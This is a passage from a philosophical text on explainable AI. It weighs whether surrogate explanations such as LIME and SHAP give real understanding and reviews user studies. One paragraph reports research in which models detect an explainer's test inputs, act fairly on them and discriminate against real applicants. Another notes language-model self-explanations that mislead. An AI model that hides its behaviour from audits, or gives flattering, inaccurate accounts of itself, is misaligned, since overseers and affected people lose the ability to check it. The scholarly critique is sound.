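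Their tests for a good idealization have also converged. Gurova compares the effectiveness condition with Khalifa's conditions for accepting an idealization: it must lead to new predictions, answer why-questions and help people control things. She argues that both ultimately depend on the inferences people can draw. Khalifa, however, applies these conditions only to claims that a person accepts without believing, and he still requires the explanation the person believes to be approximately true.

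The substantive disagreement therefore concerns false theories that people believed. Elgin's argument from idealizations doesn't apply to these, since scientists don't believe their idealizations. She needs the argument from history instead, and her main example, Copernicus, was nearly right about Earth's orbit. Priestley was much further from the truth about combustion. De Regt and Gijsbers would credit him with some understanding of combustion because his theory was effective, while Khalifa would say he was at best on the right track. A philosopher could accept everything Elgin says about models and still agree with Khalifa about Priestley.

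## Surrogate models as idealizations of opaque models

Physicists who use the ideal gas model know that its assumptions are false, yet hardly anyone denies that they understand gases. If a surrogate model's falsehoods are similarly harmless, people could use it to understand an opaque model. Critics of post-hoc methods reject the comparison because they think a surrogate provides plausible reasons after the event, much as a person may rationalize an impulsive decision.

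### The rationalization objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". She reasoned that a surrogate that matched the opaque model in every case would make that model unnecessary, so any surrogate worth building must differ from it in some cases. She concluded that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. Boris Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that the reasons a post-hoc method produces need not be the actual reasons for the output. They called the apparent benefit "fool's gold" and the result "ersatz understanding". In a 2023 law review article, Babic and Cohen described the algorithms as "insincere-by-design" and often of very little value to legislators.

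Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the opaque model.
2. A surrogate is imperfectly faithful, so its outputs sometimes differ from the opaque model's.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

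The critics make the stronger claim that the understanding is counterfeit. Fleisher gives their argument a weaker conclusion because it is easier to defend and would still mean that post-hoc methods are inadequate for their purposes.

The first two premises are true of the linear surrogate for the loan model, 3x + 3y − 9. It adds where the model multiplies, and it gives the wrong verdict for 4 of the 36 possible applicants. Strictly speaking, the second premise entails the first, because two procedures with different outputs can't compute the same function. But the critics also worry about method, and a surrogate could match every output and still work differently from the model.

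Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. The ideal gas law gives the wrong pressure for a dense gas, and its usual derivation leaves out the forces between molecules. If these two faults were enough to prevent significant understanding, physicists could learn little about gases from the law.

### What makes a falsehood an idealization

A simple, false formula may be just a mistake, so Fleisher needs a way to tell idealizations from mistakes. He identifies three benefits of idealization in science and argues that LIME's surrogates provide all three.

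A surrogate model idealizes an opaque model partly by simplifying it. A person with enough time could work through a LIME surrogate with pen and paper, which nobody could do with a large network.

Sullivan and Khalifa also discuss flagging, Strevens's idea that scientists set a factor to zero to show that it makes no difference. LIME does something similar when it greys out part of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies, but LIME greyed out the animal and left the snow in the background visible. The developers could see that the classifier was detecting snow, which was common in its training photographs of wolves.

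The third benefit is focus on a particular causal pattern, which can require scientists to leave out things that make a difference. Vampire bats must feed every night, and a bat that has found blood will share it with one that hasn't. In 1984 Gerald Wilkinson modelled this as a repeated game in which the bats do better in the long run by returning favours. Models of this kind treat the population as infinite and reproduction as asexual. Chance and sexual reproduction affect which traits spread, but biologists leave them out because they would obscure the effect of reciprocity. LIME similarly ignores the effects of large changes to an input. Fleisher thinks this suits a loan applicant, who can act on learning that a small rise in income would help.

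However, flagging and focus give omissions different meanings. A zero in the gas model means that a factor hardly matters, while a factor missing from the bat model may matter a great deal. Biologists know which kind of omission they are dealing with, but someone reading a LIME list may not. The bank's software, for example, refuses everyone under 18. If a forty-year-old asks why it refused her, a local explanation would give her age a weight of zero. This is correct for small changes in her age, but she might conclude that the bank never considers age.

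Fleisher treats the three benefits as evidence that a misrepresentation is an idealization, but accepts that this evidence can mislead. A surrogate must also meet the standards for trusting any scientific model, such as fitting the data and predicting new cases. His argument therefore removes an objection in principle but doesn't show that any particular surrogate provides understanding. He concedes that successful uses of current methods may be rare. Philosophers have continued to discuss the comparison, including Knoks and Raleigh (2025) in *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models*, published in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

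### Knowing where the surrogate fails

In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM had a nitrogen pollution model that assumed nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The cut-off simplified the calculation but overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) contrasts this case with the ideal gas law. Both contain falsehoods, but the one in the Dutch model distorted what people wanted to know. She adds that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to recognize its idealizations. Most people who receive a post-hoc explanation lack comparable knowledge of machine learning.

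The loan surrogate leaves out the term (x − 3)(y − 3). This term can be used to tell where the surrogate will fail, just as physicists use the extra terms in the virial equation to tell when the ideal gas law will fail. It is zero whenever either rating is 3, so the surrogate gives the exact score for the applicant at (3,3) if only one of her ratings changes, however large the change. At (6,1) the term is 3 × (−2) = −6, so the surrogate's score is too high by 6, which is half the pass mark.

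A bank employee with access to the model can calculate that the formula 3x + 3y − 9 works at (3,3) and fails at (6,1), but an applicant with only the formula can't. LIME warns its users when it can't find a reasonably faithful surrogate, but a good average fit near one case doesn't show them how far from that case the surrogate stays accurate. For the comparison with physics to hold for applicants, the bank would have to tell them the formula's limits when it sends them the formula.

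### When the target is another model

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez argues that surrogates differ from the simple models scientists use because a surrogate is about the opaque model, which itself may or may not represent anything well. An economist's toy model, by contrast, is about the economy, just as a detailed model of the same economy is. Páez focuses on global surrogates that non-experts can follow, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees. In one of his examples, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, sorted patients by their risk of type 2 diabetes, and Bastani and colleagues extracted a single tree from it.

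Páez considers whether such surrogates fit either of two standard kinds of idealization, and concludes that they are not Galilean idealizations. Scientists introduce a Galilean idealization because they can't yet do the full calculation, and they hope to remove it when their methods improve. Developers who build a surrogate can already run the full model, and if they removed all the surrogate's distortions, they would get back the opaque model they wanted to explain.

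The loan surrogate illustrates his point, because adding the term (x − 3)(y − 3) turns it back into the loan model. But people can use a more accurate account to check an idealization without replacing it. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that the standard philosophical account of removing idealizations is itself too idealized, and that scientists can justify what they infer from a model in other ways. For example, a developer could calculate the missing term for the applicants who will receive the formula, then give them only the formula and its limits.

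An Aristotelian idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference. Páez puts Strevens's account in this category and argues that surrogates don't belong there either, because developers can usually build many equally accurate ones that rely on different features. Machine-learning researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Páez says a factor either makes a difference or it doesn't, so a true account of the difference-makers couldn't vary in this way. He thinks surrogates vary because there is "no known ground truth" for them to match.

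Two simple rules for the loan model show how the effect arises. One approves anyone whose ratings add up to at least 8. The other approves anyone whose ratings are both at least 3, with at least one of them 4 or more. Each matches the model's decision on 34 of the 36 applicants. The adding rule wrongly refuses (3,4) and (4,3), and the minimum rule wrongly refuses (2,6) and (6,2).

| Applicant | What the adding rule implies | What the minimum rule implies | What the model requires |
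|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3) | two more points in total | one more point on either rating | one more point on either rating |
| (2,5) | one more point on either rating | one more point of x | one more point on either rating |

The rules are equally faithful overall, yet the minimum rule gives better advice at (3,3) and the adding rule at (2,5). This supports Páez's claim that the best surrogate depends on who will use it and for what, but not his claim about ground truth. Which rule is right about an applicant depends on the model's verdict, and anyone who can submit ratings to the model can check it. The passage he quotes from Letham and colleagues to support the claim about ground truth is about rule lists that they trained directly on data, so it concerns rival models of the data rather than rival surrogates for one opaque model.

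Páez rejects both kinds of idealization, so he explains the value of surrogates by what people can do with them. A patient can use the diabetes tree to see which combinations of cholesterol and smoking the model treats as high risk, and a developer can use it to look for faults. Páez calls what they gain non-factive objectual understanding. But if the patient draws correct conclusions about how the model would classify her, a factivist can say that her understanding consists of those conclusions, and that the tree's simplifications only helped her reach them.

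### Disagreement and manipulation

Two post-hoc methods can give different explanations of the same output. Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that this happens often, and Fleisher and Sullivan both cite their work. Some of these conflicts arise because the methods are used to answer different questions, as the loan model can illustrate.

SHAP, LIME's best-known rival, borrows a technique from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. It starts from the average output and works out how much of the difference each input accounts for. Suppose all 36 pairs of ratings are equally common, which makes the average score 12.25. The applicant at (6,3) scores 18, and the bank approves her. If one learns first that her x is 6, the expected score rises to 21, a gain of 8.75. Learning that her y is 3 then lowers it to 18, a loss of 3. In the other order, y lowers the expected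 score by 1.75 and x raises it by 7.5. SHAP averages over the two orders:

contribution of x = (8.75 + 7.5) / 2 ≈ 8.1

contribution of y = (−3 − 1.75) / 2 ≈ −2.4

SHAP compares the applicant with the average, and by that comparison x is the more important rating. A linear surrogate built at (6,3) is 3x + 6y − 18, which shows what one more point on each rating would add and gives y twice the weight of x. Both results are correct, but a user who sees only the two rankings, each labelled "most important features", will reasonably think that one of them must be wrong.

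Other inconsistencies are harder to excuse. Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the input data, a common preparatory step that did not affect the model's performance, and several methods then attributed its output to the wrong features. Ghorbani and colleagues made imperceptible changes to inputs that left the predicted label the same but produced very different explanations. Physicists also use models that contradict each other, such as two models of the atomic nucleus, but they know what each is good for, whereas users get no such guidance from an explanation that changes when nothing relevant has changed.

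People can also design models so that their explanations mislead. In 2020, Slack and colleagues got LIME and SHAP to produce explanations that hid the feature a classifier relied on most. LIME explains a model by testing it on artificial variants of an input, so a dishonest lender could build a model that detects these variants and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The comparison with physics fails here because physical systems such as gases are not designed to deceive the people who study them.

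### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone doesn't discredit an explanation. But she thinks he shows only that LIME aims at a respectable kind of idealization, and leaves open whether it succeeds. Her framework asks researchers to do four things:

1. State the purpose of the explanation, such as helping people understand the model, building trust, or giving an applicant advice she can act on.
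2. Identify the kind of idealization involved and justify it for that purpose. Sullivan takes Strevens's account as her working example, on which a model may distort only what makes no difference.
3. State the ideals behind that kind of idealization, in this case simplicity and isolating the difference-makers, and turn them into a rule that a surrogate can pass or fail.
4. Check that the people who receive the explanation know what it is for and that it is an idealization.

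A method fails if it falls short at any stage, or if the stages don't fit together. Building trust, for example, is an ambiguous purpose. Some people trust a decision only when they understand the reasons for it, whereas patients often trust a doctor without understanding the diagnosis. An idealization good enough for one kind of trust may not be good enough for the other.

For the third stage, Sullivan proposes three possible rules. With b for the opaque model and e for the surrogate, they are:

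- *Map*: b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination*: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any set of features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. The verdict must stay the same when researchers remove them.
- *Prob*: for every input x, the probability that one of the other rules holds is above some threshold t.

The loan surrogate fails *map* because it gets four applicants wrong. It gets 89% of applicants right, so it passes the probabilistic version with a threshold of 0.8 but fails with one of 0.9. Sullivan suspects that 0.8 is too low a threshold for finding out what caused a decision. She cites a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often scored lower.

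The line passes *elimination* automatically, even though it is wrong about (6,1), because it treats neither rating as irrelevant and so there is nothing to remove. The rule detects features that a surrogate wrongly ignores, but not mistakes about how features combine. Sullivan suggests that a surrogate may need to pass both *map* and *elimination*, which would exclude the line. Requiring both wouldn't exclude ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, which matches every score the loan model gives but describes a different calculation. Someone who wants to understand the mechanism would need a further rule about the intermediate steps.

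The purpose also determines whether a method may treat features as independent. Sullivan separates how the surrogate represents the opaque model from how the opaque model relates to the world. Suppose a longer working day would raise an applicant's income rating but lower some other rating. An explanation of how the model scores her can ignore this connection, especially if the model ignores it too, but advice about how to get the loan can't, because working longer would change both ratings. The multiplication in the loan model, by contrast, is part of the model itself, so a surrogate that leaves it out may mislead people about the model even if the two ratings are unrelated in real life.

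Counterfactual methods raise the same problem in another form. Their defenders say these explanations can't be false, because they come from the opaque model itself. Sullivan replies that the methods still have to choose a few counterfactuals from a very large number. If an applicant's race made the biggest difference to a bank's decision to refuse her, advice about what she can change won't mention her race. The advice may be true, but it would mislead her if the bank presented it as the reason for the refusal.

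Sullivan finds a widespread risk that post-hoc methods fail if they are supposed to distort only what makes no difference. She suggests that researchers could aim for a different kind of idealization and use several imperfect models together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. The auditor who worked out the multiplication rule from 36 local lines did something similar, although each line alone is false. Using several methods also makes manipulation harder. The attacks that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, though those designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But somebody has to decide how to combine conflicting explanations, and people may find several explanations more confusing than one. Sullivan therefore doubts that the approach would be much use outside technical audits.

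### From the model to the world

Scientists sometimes use post-hoc methods to learn about the world through a model. If a network predicts a disease well and an explanation correctly shows which features it uses, researchers may conclude that those features are part of the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that good predictions and a faithful explanation don't justify this conclusion. They represent the chain of approximations as

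f ← h ← g

where f is the phenomenon, h is the model that approximates it, and g is the explanation that approximates the model. Reliability is a matter of whether the outputs of h match the outcomes of f. Faithfulness is a matter of whether g describes h correctly. Neither involves checking whether the model works in the way that the phenomenon works.

A study by DeGrave and colleagues illustrates the danger. They trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays, and saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right. The maps were accurate, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers had nothing to do with the infection. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which the networks had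 learned to tell apart. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

Oh and Jin then imagine a misleading feature that no available test would expose. In their example, sick patients in every hospital always lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease would make the same predictions about every patient researchers could find. To tell the models apart, researchers would need a sick patient who lies as healthy patients do, and they would have to know enough about the disease to create or look for such a case.

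The problem remains even if the model has no misleading features and is right about every possible input. One such model might share the phenomenon's internal structure, while another produces the same outputs in a different way, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who has the first model and believes its explanation describes the world will be right, but only by luck, since she would have had equally good grounds for believing the same of the second model's explanation. A more detailed explanation of the network's circuits wouldn't help, as it would still be about the network.

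This last step seems to prove too much, because evidence for a scientific theory is nearly always compatible with the theory being false, and scientists can still be justified in believing it. Oh and Jin therefore need their further claim that machine-learning models ordinarily track things through structures unlike those of the things themselves. If that is right, a scientist has no reason to assume that her model is an exception. They respond similarly to the suggestion that developers could build the correct causal structure into the model from the start. The developers would already have to know that structure, so they would not have discovered it with the model.

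Oh and Jin do allow a weaker kind of understanding. A faithful explanation can suggest how the phenomenon *might* work and draw attention to connections worth investigating, which they count as a modest form of objectual understanding. Even this needs support from outside the model, such as an established theory or an experiment. Sullivan is more optimistic, arguing in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine-learning models in science can succeed as highly idealized toy models although they don't resemble their targets. But Oh and Jin point out that her account also relies on something beyond the model to connect it with the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sets similar conditions, supporting the use of post-hoc methods in science provided that researchers admit that the explanations are approximate and test them.

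The patient who studies the diabetes tree should be equally careful. The tree may correctly show that the model would lower her risk score if she stopped smoking, but medical research is needed to establish whether stopping would lower her risk of diabetes. Páez accepts that surrogates don't supply this causal information by themselves.

### Three verdicts on the loan surrogate

Suppose the bank gives its formula, 3x + 3y − 9, to an applicant whose ratings are both 3, and she takes it literally. She will believe that the two ratings count independently, so that each extra point of x adds three to anyone's score, whatever their y. This belief is false, and whether it prevents her from understanding the model depends partly on whether it is central.

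The belief is peripheral if she wants to know whether one more point would have been enough. The term that the line leaves out, (x − 3)(y − 3), is zero when only one of her ratings changes, so she correctly concludes that she fell three short and that one more point on either rating would have made up the difference. But the same belief is central, and wrong, if she wants to know how the bank combines the ratings. A point on either rating is worth three to her because the other rating is 3, but she can't give this explanation.

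For the applicant at (6,1), the belief is central even to the simplest question. The formula gives him a score of 12 and approves him, but the bank scored him at 6 and refused him. The missing term accounts for the whole difference. The formula can't explain his refusal because it wrongly predicts that he would be approved.

| Applicant and question | Strict factivist | Moderate factivist | Non-factivist |
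|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3): would one more point be enough? | she understands only the true part, that changing one rating adds three per point | she understands, because the false belief is peripheral | she understands, because the line works for her |
| (3,3): how does the bank combine the ratings? | she does not understand | she does not understand, because the false belief is central | she may understand a little, because the line is right about 32 of 36 verdicts |
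| (6,1): why did the bank refuse? | he does not understand | he does not understand | he does not understand |

The positions differ most over how the bank combines the ratings. De Regt and Gijsbers could credit the applicant at (3,3) with a little understanding because her false theory is fairly effective. Elgin's argument from idealizations gives less support for crediting her, because Elgin defends falsehoods that people accept while knowing their limits, and this applicant simply believes hers.

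The line's accuracy also depends on where the bank builds it. A line built at (6,1) is x + 6y − 6. It also treats the ratings as independent, but it correctly gives the applicant at (6,1) a score of 6 and implies that one more point of y would be enough for approval. However, it wrongly gives the applicant at (3,3) a score of 15 and approves her. So the claim that the ratings are independent, though false everywhere, is peripheral only to questions about small changes near the point where the bank built the line.

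This is easy to see in the loan model because the error is a single term. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* argues that many scientific models distort their targets as a whole, so nobody can isolate the false parts and show that they are harmless. If surrogates for large networks are like that, the question of whether one false claim is central may have no clear answer. The paper proposes justifying such models by universality, the fact that systems with very different details can behave alike. A surrogate does behave like the opaque model in some range of cases, but its users still have to know that range.

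The bank could avoid the dispute if, instead of sending the formula, it told the applicant at (3,3) that one more point on either rating, with the other unchanged, would add three to her score and secure the loan. This statement is as short as the formula and entirely true, so even a strict factivist could accept it. For a network with thousands of inputs, nobody can write down the missing terms so neatly, and developers would have to test how far a statement like this holds.

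## Testing whether people understand

A bank can send the applicant at (3,3) a short, true statement about its decision to refuse her and still not know whether she has understood it. If XAI aims at understanding, researchers need a way to tell when they have achieved it. They have to test the person as well as compare the explanation with the model, because understanding is something a person has.

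### Six abilities

Speith and colleagues propose that XAI researchers treat understanding as a set of abilities. They set four criteria for a useful conception of understanding. It should be plausible to researchers in all the disciplines that contribute to XAI, from computer science to law. It should distinguish the forms of understanding that different people need. It should allow researchers to measure understanding in experiments. Finally, it should make clear how understanding helps people get what they want from AI systems, such as fairness or accountability.

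Some philosophers describe understanding in terms of mental representations, which are hard to measure because nobody can observe them. Abilities are easier to test. Speith and colleagues sort them into six groups, which they illustrate with an AI system that ranks job applicants.

| Ability | In the hiring example | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | A manager sees that the output ranks an applicant tenth | Most studies take it for granted |
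| Assessing | An applicant can judge whether her rejection was reasonable | Participants choose between equally accurate models that work differently |
| Predicting | A job consultant can tell roughly how the system will rank a client | Participants predict the output for new inputs |
| Intervening | An applicant can change her application to rank higher | Participants find which values to change in a decision tree to get a different output |
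| Explaining | Someone can say which features led to a ranking, and how | Participants find the source of a model's errors |
| Designing | A developer can specify the parts of such a system and how they work together | Speith and colleagues know of no experiments |

The abilities further down the table tend to be more demanding, although Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. This order does not always hold. For example, someone may know how the system arrived at a ranking and be able to explain it, but know too little about the job to judge whether the ranking was appropriate. XAI methods should not always aim for the most demanding abilities. An applicant who wants to do better next time needs to be able to intervene, while an auditor needs to assess whether the system is fair now and predict whether it will stay fair.

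One objection is that abilities result from understanding but don't constitute it. A person who can't speak may understand a model without being able to explain it, and someone who doesn't understand it may repeat an explanation by rote or predict an output by luck. Speith and colleagues answer that researchers can detect rote repetition by asking for the explanation in other words, and lucky guesses by asking about a range of what-if cases. They accept that, on a more demanding philosophical account, abilities are only fallible signs of understanding. Strict factivists and non-factivists could therefore use the same tests and still disagree about what understanding is.

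### Feeling and performance

The easiest way to find out whether people understand a model is to ask them. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that make recommendations to groups, measured how well participants felt they understood the model by having them rate statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave." It also measured their performance on six questions with right and wrong answers. In one type of question, participants chose what the model would recommend in a new scenario.

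Performance tests take several forms. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes between forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model would do if the input changed. Other researchers ask participants to name the decisive feature or spot a bad model. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. The researchers selected the images so that only people who understood the explanations could choose correctly.

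Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports because these can't distinguish a sense of understanding from the abilities that should come with it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how large this gap can be in 2002, when they asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that participants systematically overestimated how well they understood the objects.

Explanations don't always make people feel that they understand more. In a loan task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who saw only that information. This doesn't show that they learned less, because a good explanation may make people aware of how little they had understood.

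### Saliency maps, rules and counterfactuals

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people predict what an image classifier will do. Their 64 participants looked at 14 photographs and predicted whether the network would recognize a cat or a horse in each. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar images showing the network's successes and errors. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these images.

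Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without maps and about 50% for blind guessing. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. The maps did help people notice some of the features the network was sensitive to. Knowing which parts of an input affect a network's output seems to be of limited use to someone who doesn't know how the network uses them.

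Páez describes a 2021 experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, rules and counterfactual examples. Participants had to identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual examples alone improved neither ability compared with no explanation. Rules helped people identify the decisive factor but did not help them predict the advice.

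Páez uses this experiment against methods that explain one case at a time. It supports his criticism of counterfactuals but counts against his preference for surrogates made of rules or trees, since the rules also failed the harder test. A 2009 study by Lim and colleagues gives him better support, because it suggests that decision rules improve understanding more than counterfactuals do.

A more recent experiment suggests that the form of the counterfactual matters. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares point counterfactuals, which give a single changed case, with interval counterfactuals, which give a range. For the applicant at (3,3), a point counterfactual might be that the bank would have approved her with an x of 4. An interval counterfactual might be that the bank would have approved her with any x from 4 to 6, as long as her y stayed at 3. Participants who saw intervals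 understood the model significantly better than a control group without explanations, while those who saw points did not. This fits Stefan Buijsman's view, which Páez cites, that a counterfactual is helpful only when it suggests a reasonable generalization, since an interval already contains a small generalization. Even so, the study found only limited transfer of understanding.

Many explanation methods are never tested on people. Keane and colleagues found in 2021 that only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a user study. The results of user studies often conflict. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues that found inconsistent effects on trust, usability, understanding and how well people perform with AI help.

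### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write fluent explanations of their own answers and other models' outputs. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people felt they understood an AI system better, and trusted it more, when a language model's text accompanied the usual XAI visualizations. Both results concern what people felt, so they don't show that anyone could predict the system's behavior better.

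In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) measured both confidence and accuracy. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and the language model GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question. The volunteers did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

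Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people anticipate the model. That is a generous reading of a two-point percentage gain in a small sample, and some of the gain may come from seeing the questions a second time. Confidence rose much more than any improvement in accuracy could justify.

The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question, but that plausible details sometimes misled people. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would answer that police officers are in danger, although the comparison didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

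The results also depend heavily on the follow-up questions. Without explanations, participants were right 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a word such as "some" to "most", but 36% of the time when it changed an assumption behind the original question. In the easier cases, people could often expect the same answer again, so an explanation could add little.

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers use a language model in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimates how useful explanations are to people by measuring how much they help one model predict another. Hong and Roth's results give reason for caution about this substitution. Explanations improved the accuracy of their weaker model judge by about 30 percentage points and that of their stronger judge by about 15, but the judges' predictions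 matched those of the human participants only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that an explanation can make predictions worse. After training, language models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and many were wrong. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. These predictors were also models, so people might react differently.

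Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose that language models write explanations that answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of describing how the algorithm reached its decision. They base the proposal partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. Interviews can show what people want from an explanation, but not what it would teach them about the model. For example, a nurse might receive a medically sound reason for changing a dose, even though that reason played no part in the system's recommendation. Meske and colleagues recognize that designers will have to keep such explanations faithful.

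### Varying the accuracy of an explanation

None of these experiments isolates the effect of falsehood, because different kinds of explanation also differ in length, format and complexity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the explanations' accuracy. Their 200 participants saw line charts of random fluctuations, each with either a peak or a valley added. A simulated AI put charts with an added peak in class A and charts with an added valley in class B. A coloured highlight marked the part of the chart that determined the classification.

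Baer and colleagues put the highlight in the right place for one group and shifted it for the others, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part of the chart that determined its class. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
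|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants predicted clearly worse when the highlights were 70% accurate than when they were 100% accurate. There was no meaningful further drop at 55%, where people did little better than guess. The result at 85% was inconclusive. With fully accurate highlights, some participants predicted very well and others hardly better than chance, whereas no participant in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 75% right. The highlights' accuracy therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, but it didn't guarantee understanding, even of a simple rule.

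Participants' sense of understanding fell more slowly. With a fully accurate highlight, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still agreed when barely half of the highlight was in the right place. Self-ratings were related to performance only in the group with fully accurate highlights, and mostly among people who predicted well, so they were least informative about people who had failed to understand.

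This is evidence against careless falsehoods but not against idealizations. A misplaced highlight is as complicated as a correct one, so participants gained nothing from the error. Baer and colleagues also had no group without explanations, so they can't tell whether a partly misplaced highlight is better or worse than none.

Other studies suggest that simplicity helps. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 1,250 people, in which participants estimated a model's output better when it used two features instead of eight and they could see the weights. But the model itself was simpler, so simplicity didn't require a false explanation. Baer and colleagues mention a study of saliency maps in which, for some sets of images, people made worse predictions when the maps were more accurate. They suspect that the accurate maps were harder to read.

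To test whether a false but simple account can help, researchers would have to vary truth and simplicity separately. They could give one group the linear surrogate for the loan model, 3x + 3y − 9, and another the true rule. Someone who applied the surrogate perfectly would get 32 of the 36 verdicts right, so the surrogate would do better if people with the true rule made more than four mistakes. People are unlikely to make that many when the rule is to multiply two small numbers, but almost certain to when the true account is a list of millions of weights.

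The choice of test cases could decide the result, as it did for Hong and Roth. People using the line would get full marks on a test limited to applicants close to (3,3), but no marks on one limited to (1,6), (2,5), (5,2) and (6,1).

### What a correct prediction shows

A person can predict a model's output well and still be wrong about how the model works. In Baer and colleagues' group with fully accurate highlights, 23 people correctly predicted the model's output on at least 16 of the 20 test charts, but only 12 of them named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one and two named none.

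The nine may have functional understanding but a false picture of the rule, like the loan broker who thinks that the bank adds the ratings. Or they may have picked up the right pattern without being able to put it into words, like the person who learns from Lipton's orrery. One written answer isn't enough to tell which. Baer and colleagues suggest that researchers could ask participants to think aloud as they predict, or interview them afterwards.

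Researchers could also ask questions that someone with only functional understanding would answer differently from someone who grasps the rule. For example, they could ask what would happen if the bank raised its pass mark to 13. Someone who had only memorized the 36 verdicts couldn't say. Someone who thinks the bank calculates ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4 would still pass the test, unless the researchers also asked about the intermediate steps.

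### Whether correct answers presuppose truth

Researchers score a prediction by comparing it with what the model actually does. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski make the same standard part of their definition of understanding. Kuorikoski equates understanding with "the ability to draw correct counterfactual what-if inferences". According to Páez, this commits them to a factive view, because a person who draws incorrect inferences presumably lacks understanding. Páez also ties understanding to successful use, so he seems to reintroduce a truth requirement.

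He replies that a view based on what-if inferences can hardly keep such a requirement. Many claims about what would have happened are impossible to check. People accept them because they follow from a theory or a causal model, which nobody can conclusively confirm either. He prefers de Regt's standards of intelligibility, consistency and fit with the observations, which a false theory can meet.

This reply is weak when the question is about an AI model, because anyone with access to the loan model can enter (4,3) and see whether it approves. If nobody can check a what-if claim, people can't be certain whether it is true, but that doesn't remove the requirement that it be true. Páez's point is stronger for questions about the world, such as whether an applicant would have repaid the loan if she had changed jobs.

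He could reply better by using Ylikoski's view that only correct performance matters, however a person achieves it. Correctness then applies to a person's answers, not to the beliefs behind them. The broker gets all 36 verdicts right with a false belief about addition and a list of exceptions. Tests of prediction therefore require true counterfactuals, which a non-factivist can accept, but they don't require a true account of the mechanism.

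Harder tests narrow this gap but don't close it. Fewer false accounts produce the right answers when the what-if questions are more varied, and a moderate factivist can point out that the accounts that still pass are usually right about what is central. How much falsehood a test allows also depends on its pass mark, just as Sullivan's probabilistic rule for surrogates depends on its threshold.

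## Decisions for which people are owed the true reasons

The loan broker wrongly thinks that the bank adds the two ratings, with exceptions for four lopsided pairs, but she can still predict every verdict, and her mistake harms nobody. It would be different if the bank gave a refused applicant the same false account as its reason for the decision. It is widely accepted that lenders, parole boards and hospitals owe reasons to the people who have to live with their decisions. It is less clear whether those reasons have to be the ones that produced the decision.

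### Explaining a decision and justifying it

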